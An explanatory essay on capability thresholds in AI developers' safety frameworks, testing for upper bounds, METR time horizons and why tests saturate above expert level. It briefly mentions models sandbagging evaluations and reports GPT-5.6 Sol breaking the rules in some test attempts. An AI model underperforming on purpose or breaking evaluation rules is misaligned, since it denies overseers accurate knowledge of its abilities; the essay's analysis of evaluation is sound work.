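# Capability thresholds above human-expert AI research, and why tests struggle to define them

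## Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stronger precautions. In this document, the developer lists its thresholds, explains how it will test for them, and says what it will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google in May 2024. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to test their models for severe risks and take any precautions those risks required.

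Most capability thresholds concern a particular harm, such as help with building a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. The highest ones concern AI research itself, and a model reaches them when it can do the work of a developer's own researchers or make AI progress much faster. One argument is that nobody can set a usable threshold above those, because the tests compare models with human experts and rely on answers that are already known.

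### How a framework works

A developer first identifies a dangerous ability by writing a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm and what the system would need to be able to do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a threshold as the minimal set of abilities a model must have to cause the harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also sets conditions for which dangers get a threshold. The harm must be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that people could not already cause it with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must also be able to build or borrow tests that closely track the danger. If it cannot yet measure an ability rigorously, it puts that ability on a separate list for further research.

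Capability evaluations come next. These tests measure the dangerous ability indirectly, because no company will give a model to novices to see whether they cause an epidemic. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and include topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. For each automated test, the company sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that would suggest the model may have the dangerous ability.

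Evaluators try to get the model's best performance on these tests. OpenAI uses a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the test results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get the model to show the ability. The group considers the scores but isn't bound by them, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. At Critical, the more serious of its two levels, it must also have them during development.

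OpenAI went through these steps in public in the summer of 2026 with a model named Astra. In August, it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after reaching this conclusion on August 7, the company extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, although it had not yet shown that the model had the ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, reports further tests and concludes that Astra did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without anyone guiding each step.

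Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance in October 2024, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It began instead to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

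### Upper bounds

Capability evaluations usually aim to establish an upper bound, which is evidence that a model's ability is no greater than some level. Suppose that making a certain weapon takes skilled laboratory work, and that a model cannot talk a novice through even a routine procedure. Then the model cannot supply what the novice lacks, so it does not pose this danger, whatever else it does well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry account of testing practice, calls this kind of test a bottleneck assessment. By the same reasoning, Google treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm.

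Passing the test does not show that a model is dangerous, because the test covers an ability that is necessary for the danger but usually far from sufficient. A model that can explain one routine procedure may still be useless for the rest of the project.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass their test 95% of the time, and a harmless one would pass it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a failure lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2%, while a pass raises it only to about 32%. Evaluators deliberately choose a test easier than the dangerous task itself so that a dangerous model will almost never fail it, but this means many harmless models will also pass.

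When a model passes a test, evaluators look for a more demanding one. The Forum describes a rough order. A developer can first check whether a new model scores below an older one that it has judged safe. If that does not rule out the danger, it can test for bottlenecks. If no bottleneck remains, it can simulate large parts of the threat. For instance, it can have novices attempt a sequence of laboratory steps with and without the model, and count how many more succeed with it.

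All of this assumes that the model has done its best. A score shows only that the model can do at least this much. To treat it as an upper bound, evaluators must also assume that nobody could get much more out of the same model. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to draw ability out of existing models. A model can also score low because it refuses to answer, or because it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a dangerous model in the invented example failed the test 30% of the time instead of 5%, a failure would lower the suspicion that the model is dangerous only to 13%.

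Developers allow for this by leaving a margin. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each actual threshold, to flag a model when Google might reach the actual threshold before its next full assessment. Google thinks the difficulty is smaller for AI research, because it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does itself. It can therefore look at its own progress as well as test scores.

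### An invented example

Suppose a developer writes ten tasks to test whether its models can do AI research as well as an expert. In one, the model must find the fault that makes a training run fail. In another, it must make a slow program run as fast as possible. In a third, it must predict which of two training recipes will produce the better model.

The developer pays five experienced researchers to attempt all ten tasks. Each task takes them between 2 and 30 hours, with an average of 8, and a typical researcher solves eight of the ten. These results are the **human baseline**, meaning the measured performance, time or cost of people doing the same task as the model.

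The developer also has an answer to every task before the test begins. Whoever planted the fault knows which line it is on. An engineer has already cut the slow program's running time from ten minutes to two. Colleagues have trained models with both recipes and seen which recipe produced the better model. Graders mark the model's work against these **known solutions**, which are answers or reference results that exist before the test.

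Since the typical researcher solves eight, the developer treats any score below 8 as evidence that a model is not yet at expert level. Its first model scores 3, which is low enough that, even if clumsy testing lowered its score somewhat, the model is not close to replacing anyone on the research staff.

The next model scores 7, which is still below 8, so the formal conclusion is the same. But with only ten tasks, one lucky attempt would close the gap, and better instructions might too. A prudent developer would now gather evidence that takes longer to collect, or start preparing the precautions that go with the threshold.

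The third model scores 10 out of 10, so the score no longer puts an upper bound on its ability. The developer knows that the model does at least as well as the developer's experts on these ten tasks, but can't tell from the score how much better it is. A fourth, far stronger model also scores 10. The test has reached **saturation**, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer separates stronger ones from weaker ones. A saturated test also doesn't help evaluators judge whether a model is dangerous. If harmless and dangerous models both pass 95% of the time, evaluators who thought there was a 20% chance that a model was dangerous should still think so after it passes.

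The usual remedy is a harder test, and the Forum reports that developers do replace saturated benchmarks with more challenging ones. In the example, the developer could write ten new tasks that each take an expert a month. It would then need ten new answers and a new baseline, which would take fifty months of expert labour if five researchers each did all ten tasks. With enough money and time, a developer can do this for a test that stays within what experts can do.

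### Why AI research has its own threshold

Developers worry about what automated AI research could lead to, since devising a better training method does not itself hurt anybody. Anthropic says such automation could by itself speed up the improvement of AI so much that all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. The threshold for AI research therefore covers how fast models approach all of these dangers, rather than a single danger such as biological weapons.

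Faster progress would also strain the frameworks themselves, because testing and building safeguards take time. One sign of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement is a model that brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. If a developer ran its full tests every six months, that pace would bring thirty months' worth of 2024-style progress between one round and the next, which could use up a safety margin that used to be ample. OpenAI similarly warns that new abilities and dangers, including dangers to human control of the system, could arrive faster than its present oversight can find and contain them.

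Google is also concerned about theft. A thief with enough computing power might use a model that can fully automate AI research to quickly reach abilities far beyond Google's other thresholds. Google therefore recommends tighter security for such a model than for one that has reached its thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks.

Anthropic's threshold covers automated research in any field where fast progress could upset international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because that field probably suits AI systems' current strengths and is easier to assess than the others.

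The published frameworks from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI define no threshold above this point. Anthropic's highest threshold is AI that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or that dramatically accelerates AI progress. Google's is AI that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. OpenAI's is the fivefold speed-up or a "superhuman research-scientist agent", though the company said in August 2026 that it would revise the text containing this definition.

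OpenAI attaches no measure to the word "superhuman", which might suggest a level above human experts. This is one of the complaints in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. Anthropic raises the possibility of adding thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure and would trigger milder precautions.

OpenAI has since called for higher thresholds. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. According to Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, the proposal refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the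 next piece of a text, and evaluators can compute it without help from human experts. They would still have to determine which values correspond to which dangers. OpenAI offers the proposal as a starting point for shared industry standards.

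## The argument against thresholds above the expert level

A threshold for superintelligence would have to separate models that all do better than the best human researchers. The argument that nobody can set one has four premises:

1. To set a threshold, a developer needs something it can observe that differs between models below the line and models above it.
2. What developers can observe today is how well models do on tasks that people have also attempted, or whose solutions people already know.
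3. Such tasks stop separating models once the models are better than the best researchers, because all of them get top marks.
4. Nothing else can do the same job.

Therefore no developer can define a threshold above the level of the best researchers by evaluation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because it rules out every possible substitute, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

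Premises 2 and 3 are weaker than they look. A task can have a known solution without having a best possible one. In the invented test from the previous section, an engineer cut a slow program's running time from ten minutes to two. One model might get it down to a minute and another to twenty seconds, so both would beat the engineer, but by different amounts.

Evaluators can also sometimes estimate a model's accuracy without a known solution. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) addresses questions that draw on many fields. Even the best experts know only a narrow field, so none of them can confirm that an answer to such a question is right, but one may still be able to rule an answer out. Suppose each question has five options, and a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones, chosen at random. A model that answers wrongly will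 then pick the ruled-out option a quarter of the time. If it picks ruled-out options on 5% of the questions, it is wrong on about 20% of them, so evaluators can estimate its accuracy at 80% without knowing any of the right answers. However, the method needs a short list of options that includes the right answer, and a researcher with an open problem has no such list.

### Three claims that people run together

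The premises are about what developers can observe, so they bear most directly on whether anyone can measure a higher level. People who doubt higher thresholds often make two further claims, which need different answers.

One argument against thresholds above the expert level is that nobody can define them, since this would mean describing work better than any that people have done. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* recalls the old problem that a fiction writer has to be a genius to work out what a genius character would do. But a definition doesn't have to describe the work itself. "A model that finishes in a day what the best researcher finishes in a month" defines a level above the expert without requiring anyone to imagine the model's discoveries.

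A level can also be clearly defined but have no practical way of being measured. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, assumes that time horizons will eventually become infinite, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no upper limit on the length of task it can complete. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a finite number would do, because a software engineer who works for forty years and spends a quarter of that time on engineering does only ten years of it, so a model that reliably completes ten-year tasks is already superhuman. But METR gets its task lengths by timing people, and timing one person on a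 ten-year task would take ten years.

Other quantities can be measured by anyone, but nothing shows where to set the threshold. Perplexity, which OpenAI's recent proposal mentions, is an example. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which questioned 166 experts, begins by noting that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

This last difficulty also affects thresholds well below the expert level. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its precautions against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was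 a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that developers would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade governments to act.

A better test would address the objection that nobody can measure a ten-year horizon, but not the question of why the threshold should be ten years rather than five. Answering that question requires a threat model that describes what an AI model could do at ten years that it could not do at five.

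### What a usable threshold needs

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that developers' decisions about each model may become more ad hoc without thresholds set in advance. A usable threshold has to meet four requirements.

The capability must be **measurable at and beyond the threshold**. A test that saturates at the threshold fails this requirement, and the developer also needs a margin for error on both sides.

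A threshold must be **tied to a change in risk**. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends asking what risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools, which bottleneck it removes, which steps still need humans, and which physical limits remain. If a model becomes twice as good at some part of AI research but AI progress gets no faster or harder to control, the developer has no reason to add precautions.

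A threshold must be **detectable in time**. OpenAI's Critical level counts a fivefold speed-up in AI progress only once it has lasted several months. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a critique of that level, says AI could by then have gained roughly three years of normal progress.

A threshold must also be **checkable by outsiders**, because developers have reasons to want a particular answer. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, crossing one of the highest thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. Outside review can find weak evidence that insiders have accepted. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not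 adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the sample size and wording of a staff survey.

OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger overlap only partly with these requirements. Most of the criteria concern the harm, including whether people would feel it immediately or have no feasible way to prevent it.

### Five ways to surpass an expert

A model can be better than an expert because it works faster, costs less, runs in many copies, makes fewer mistakes or has better ideas.

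Suppose an experienced researcher takes 40 hours to find out why a training run failed, costs the developer $4,000, and succeeds 90% of the time. A model does the same job in one hour for $100 and succeeds 99% of the time. The developer employs 50 such researchers and can run 1,000 copies of the model, or 20 for every researcher. The model is also 40 times as fast, costs a fortieth as much, and fails a tenth as often. Each of these figures is a multiple of something the developer has measured in people, and the developer could set a threshold at any multiple, such as 100 times the researcher's speed.

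None of this requires a task that the researcher cannot do. In the previous section's example, the third and fourth models both scored 10 out of 10. If the fourth took a tenth of the time, the developer could still tell them apart by timing them. Premise 3 is therefore false for speed and cost. Reliability takes more effort to measure, because a developer would need tens of thousands of attempts, and a way to mark them all, to distinguish a model that fails once in a thousand times from one that fails once in ten thousand.

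Suppose the developer asks the researcher and the model what to study next. The researcher suggests a change to the training data that reduces the computing power needed for a given result by 5%. The model suggests a new training method that reduces it by 50%. The model's saving is ten times as large, but that ratio compares two discoveries, which both depended partly on what there was to find. It would be more informative to know how long the researcher would have taken to think of the new method, which might be a year or fifty years. If the researcher would never have thought of it, there is no human time to use as the baseline for a multiple.

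Such ideas matter a great deal in AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how employees start by carrying out tasks that others specify, later design their own approach to a goal, and at the most senior levels decide which problems are worth working on.

This may still be measurable. The AI Futures Project uses the term "research taste" for skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, and asks how much more value a project gets from each experiment as that skill improves. If a model learns as much from ten experiments as the best researcher would from a hundred, one could call its taste ten times as good. This comparison works only if somebody can judge how valuable the results are, and if the researcher could eventually learn as much as the model by running more experiments.

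### Published definitions of superhuman researchers

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote several definitions of AI researchers beyond the human level for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a superhuman AI researcher as a system that can do the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times as fast. An AI company must also be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has human researchers.

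Together these copies would do 900 times as much work as the whole research staff could do in the same period, all at the standard of its best member. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that AI software progress would be only about 25 times as fast with such a system as with people alone. Progress would increase less than labour because projects also have to wait for experiments to run. The definition is fairly precise, since it combines speed, number and cost, but it only requires the system to match the best human in the quality of its work.

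Their next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, has to be better as well. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure leads in doublings of the value of a researcher's work, and they require the AI's lead over the best researcher at an AI company to be twice that researcher's lead over the median one. If the best researcher's work is worth eight times the median researcher's, that lead is three doublings. The AI must then be six doublings ahead of the best researcher, so its work must be worth 64 times the best researcher's.

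The wording is not quite consistent. Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe the AI's lead as "2 doublings more" than the best researcher's, which in this example gives five doublings, or 32 times the value. The two descriptions agree only if the best researcher's work is worth exactly four times the median researcher's.

They could fix this in a sentence, but they would still need to measure what a researcher's work is worth. Suppose evaluators could establish only that the best researcher is worth between 4 and 16 median researchers. Using the doubled lead, the threshold would be between 16 and 256 times the best researcher, so a fourfold range in the estimate would become a sixteenfold range in the threshold.

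Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge a related problem with training such systems. A model might be trained to predict which recent research would prove most promising, but they think it is very hard to get reliable correct answers for tasks like that. They are also very unsure how long it would take to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one. They estimate 19 years for people working without AI help and with a fixed supply of computing power, with an 80% range from 2.3 to 380 years.

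AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's definitions also become vaguer above the expert level. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he defines an AI that dominates top human experts in virtually all cognitive work, at a minimum of twice their speed and a maximum of five times their cost. He places "very generally superhuman" AI above this level and describes it as much more capable than people and faster, but gives no numbers. He calls this higher level much less precise and thinks it is very hard to say much about such systems.

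So people can define levels above the best researcher, and their definitions can be precise if the difference is in speed, cost or number. If the difference is in the quality of ideas, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a formula that includes a quantity nobody yet knows how to measure, and Greenblatt gives only a description.

### Chess ratings

Chess skill can be measured above the human level. The highest official rating any person has reached is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen achieved in 2014. The best chess programs, called engines, have ratings above 3600 on the lists their testers keep. No human can give them a serious game, but the testers can still tell which engine is stronger.

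They do this by having the engines play one another. Under the Elo system, the standard method of rating chess players, the difference between two ratings predicts the score. If one player is rated D points above another, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half, and a player with a lead of 400 rating points should average about 0.91 points per game. Suppose engine A has that lead over the best human, and engine B has the same lead over engine A. Engine B is then rated 800 points above the human and should average about 0.99 points per game against that player, even though the two have never played. Testers can keep adding stronger engines to the chain without having to understand why an engine's moves are good. The top engines now rarely play rated games against people, so comparing an engine's rating with Carlsen's is only approximate,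 but this does not affect the comparison between engines.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers AI, have argued about whether Elo ratings can keep rising forever or must reach a plateau. Chess ratings should plateau eventually, because nobody can beat a perfect player. Strong engines already draw so many games from the usual starting position that testers often begin from lopsided positions to get more decisive results. But the level of the plateau depends on the game, and chess engines have kept improving for decades after passing the best humans.

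Premise 3 is therefore wrong as a general rule about measurement. Skill above the human level can still be measured as long as something other than human judgement determines who did better. In chess, the rules determine the winner, and another engine can always provide a suitable opponent.

A researcher has no opponent in this sense, but a developer could arrange a contest by giving two models the same computing power and seeing which trains the better new model. The developer would first have to decide how to score the new models, and the contest would have to be short enough to repeat. The problem would also be fixed in advance, so the contest would show little about which model is better at choosing problems.

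A chess rating also doesn't show where danger begins. Tournament organisers have to stop players from secretly consulting an engine. They need to know whether the engine is stronger than the players, but it makes hardly any difference whether it is 500 or 800 points stronger. Chess ratings meet three of the requirements, since testers can measure engines far above the human level, get results quickly and let anyone repeat the games. Organisers would still need to know something about cheating to decide which rating should matter. If developers had an equally good rating for AI researchers, they would still need to know how each increase affected the speed of AI progress or their control over their models.

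### Who doubts higher thresholds, and how strongly

Most published doubts support only part of the argument, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further than the argument does. It claims that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. If that is right, developers can't use evaluations to show that a model is below any threshold, including those at or below the expert level.

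Others expected developers to lose the argument that their models are incapable of doing harm. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR expected developers to argue instead that a capable model could not do harm under close enough observation. Both predictions were about evidence that models are safe, not about whether anyone can define a higher threshold.

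The journalist Timothy B. Lee comes closer to premise 3 in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), where he points out that most tests use well-defined tasks with easily verified results. Work that lasts weeks or months often has changing goals, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Employers struggle to judge human staff on such work too. If this is the main problem, it comes from the kind of work that evaluators want to test, and it begins before models overtake the best researchers.

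Anthropic has had difficulty even with its existing threshold. It had committed to defining the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, but dropped this commitment in March 2025, explaining that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. When it revised its threshold for automated research again in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", though it has kept the threshold.

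Critics of OpenAI's Critical level want a lower, more measurable threshold. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, about as long as a good researcher might need to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An independent body would decide when a model had reached that point. This proposal is compatible with the whole argument against thresholds above the expert level, because experts can do two-month tasks.

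Kokotajlo and Lifland do show that people can define higher levels, but they use their milestones to forecast AI progress and do not attach precautions to them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's November 2026 proposal goes further and calls for a series of thresholds for superintelligence. This can work only if premise 4 is false and developers can compare models without relying on people who can do the same work.

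## Human baselines and where they stop

METR's time horizon is the best-known scale for comparing people and models, and it can compare models too far apart in ability for any ordinary test. GPT-2, from 2019, could do tasks that take a person about two seconds, and by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could do tasks that take a person nearly two hours. In 2026, the best models began to solve almost everything that METR had paid people to do, so the scale could no longer measure how capable those models were.

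### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single steps that take a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. The longest take up to 30 hours. Seven are open-ended machine-learning research problems that people worked on for about eight hours.

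METR paid skilled professionals, most of whom had several years of relevant experience, to do the longer tasks in the same computing environment as the models. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. Altogether, people made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person successfully finishes in 2 hours and another in 8, the length is 4 hours. For 21 of the tasks, METR had no usable times, so its researchers estimated the length.

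Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. On the research problems, a model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which its chance of success is one half. The parameter β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses h and β separately for each model to make the observed successes and failures as likely as possible. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by the same factor.

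Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model should then succeed on half of 12-hour tasks and about 37% of 30-hour tasks. At 80% reliability, which is still modest, its time horizon is only h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1 hour and 11 minutes.

The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the model takes, and a model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR's live results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

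### Whose hours?

A 12-hour horizon means 12 hours of work by the people METR hired. They know their field but have never seen the project, so METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors.

Kwa and colleagues checked how much familiarity with a project matters by giving contractors real repairs from one of METR's software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One repair, adding short comments to ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93, and no model completed it in about 30 attempts. Models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratios held for longer work, a 12-hour horizon would equal between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time. The gap should be smaller on METR's main tasks, which METR designed to need little background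 knowledge. But a threshold for replacing a developer's own researchers concerns people who know their projects very well.

A task's measured length also depends on which expert attempts it. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths researchers estimate without timing anyone fall within a factor of four. Some tasks rank among the longest partly because the people who tried them happened to be slow, so the longest recorded times are probably too long. Correcting for this might lower the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure how large the effect is.

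METR leaves out failed attempts, which creates an error in the other direction. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in 10 hours, and the other two give up but would have finished in 40. METR records a length of 10 hours, whereas the geometric mean of all three times would be 25. The task then looks easier than it is, and a model that completes it gets too little credit. In the 2025 data, only 286 of about 460 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded, and on the longest tasks people often failed more than half the time.

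METR left failures out because some people seemed to get bored or lack the right expertise, and the pay scheme rewarded them for abandoning a hard task and trying another. When Kwa and colleagues measured the people the same way as the models, they got a human time horizon of only 1.5 hours, even though METR had paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low. Taken literally, it would mean o3 had already overtaken its human comparison group in early 2025.

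Kwa and colleagues point out that errors like these hardly affect long-range forecasts, because horizons grow exponentially. They found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, so even a tenfold error would shift a forecast date by only about 23 months. But for a safety threshold, 23 months is a long time for precautions to be early or late.

The kind of task matters even more. In a separate note, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work, and a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A threshold stated in hours therefore has to specify both the tasks and the people.

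### Why the upper limit disappears

To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take a person 30 hours, and a model tries each once. For simplicity, let β be 1, so the chance of success on each task is h / (h + 30). The model's estimated horizon is 30 hours if it solves five of the ten, and 270 hours if it solves nine, because 270 / (270 + 30) is 0.9.

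The table gives the range of horizons compatible with each score, using a standard exact method for calculating 95% confidence intervals.

| 30-hour tasks solved | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 30 hours | 7 to 130 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 120 hours | 24 to 1,160 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 270 hours | 37 to 11,800 hours |
| 10 of 10 | no finite estimate | 67 hours upwards, without limit |

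Going from five successes to nine raises the lower limit about fivefold and the upper limit about ninetyfold. With ten successes there is no upper limit, because a model that could do a century of work would get the same score.

METR calculates its intervals differently, but they have the same weakness. It randomly resamples its tasks thousands of times, with some tasks repeated and others left out, and fits a new curve to each sample. Suppose a model's only failures on long tasks come from 3 tasks in a set of 230. In a simple version of this procedure, about one sample in twenty would contain none of those three. Without those failures, the curve may barely fall at the long end, and the fitted horizon can be enormous.

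Easy tasks can also distort the estimate. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at everything shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, so the horizon should not have fallen. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only with a shallow curve. A shallow curve also predicts more success on long tasks, and METR had no tasks over 30 hours to correct it.

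### METR's results in 2026

METR enlarged its set to about 230 tasks at the beginning of 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already describes the enlarged set as "now nearly saturated".

On February 20, METR published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that he remembered the estimate as about 14 and a half hours, and that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 or 20. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours and 59 minutes, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Without the tasks METR had made public, the estimate would have fallen to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems.

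On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The next month, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release. This time it wanted only a quick upper bound, so it used 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some in research and development. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR reported on June 9 that it could not establish an upper bound with these tasks, and that doing so by testing alone would require additional hard tasks.

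METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. The results also fitted the general trend in AI progress, and a small amount of further information from Anthropic supported the conclusion. This evidence is a sensible basis for a judgement, but it does not measure the model's limit. The conclusion depends on the trend continuing and on METR having noticed the right weaknesses. Anthropic had faced a similar problem when its own tests saturated, and had then surveyed its staff.

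On June 26, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the rules in some of its attempts. Counting those attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as robust.

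Critics of OpenAI's Critical level would halt development once a model reaches a two-month horizon, or about 334 working hours. GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly below that threshold under METR's usual scoring. Excluding the disputed attempts left it unclear whether the model was above or below it.

Other tests that rely on human timings have had similar problems, even with much shorter tasks. *Think Fast*, a set of 37 benchmarks, measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-5.5 had saturated 4 of these benchmarks, while GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10. People could easily do longer tasks, so the ceiling here comes from the researchers' choice of tasks.

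By December 2026, METR's home page featured a report about how AI research abilities are "getting harder to measure". METR staff had given some of the reasons in April, in replies to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique that urged METR to add tasks of 16 hours to five days. They expected tasks to become exponentially harder to build and time as they got longer, and the results to become less meaningful, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not self-contained. One thought METR might be able to tell in 2027 whether AI made people ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon exceeded 200 hours.

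### What longer baselines would cost

Suppose METR added 50 tasks that each took an expert 32 hours, and wanted two successful baselines for each. This would take at least 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of expert work. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour. Kwa and colleagues use $143.61 an hour, based on a Google engineer's pay, when they compare the costs of people and models. The table applies both rates to longer tasks.

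| Length of each task | Expert hours | Cost | Shortest calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 3,200 | $160,000 to $460,000 | 4 days |
| 1 month (167 hours) | 16,700 | $835,000 to $2.4 million | 1 month |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 200,000 | $10 million to $29 million | 1 year |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 2 million | $100 million to $290 million | 10 years |

These figures hold only if every attempt succeeds. If half of all attempts fail, and each failure takes as long as a success, the hours and costs double. The figures also exclude the work of designing the tasks and checking that they are fair.

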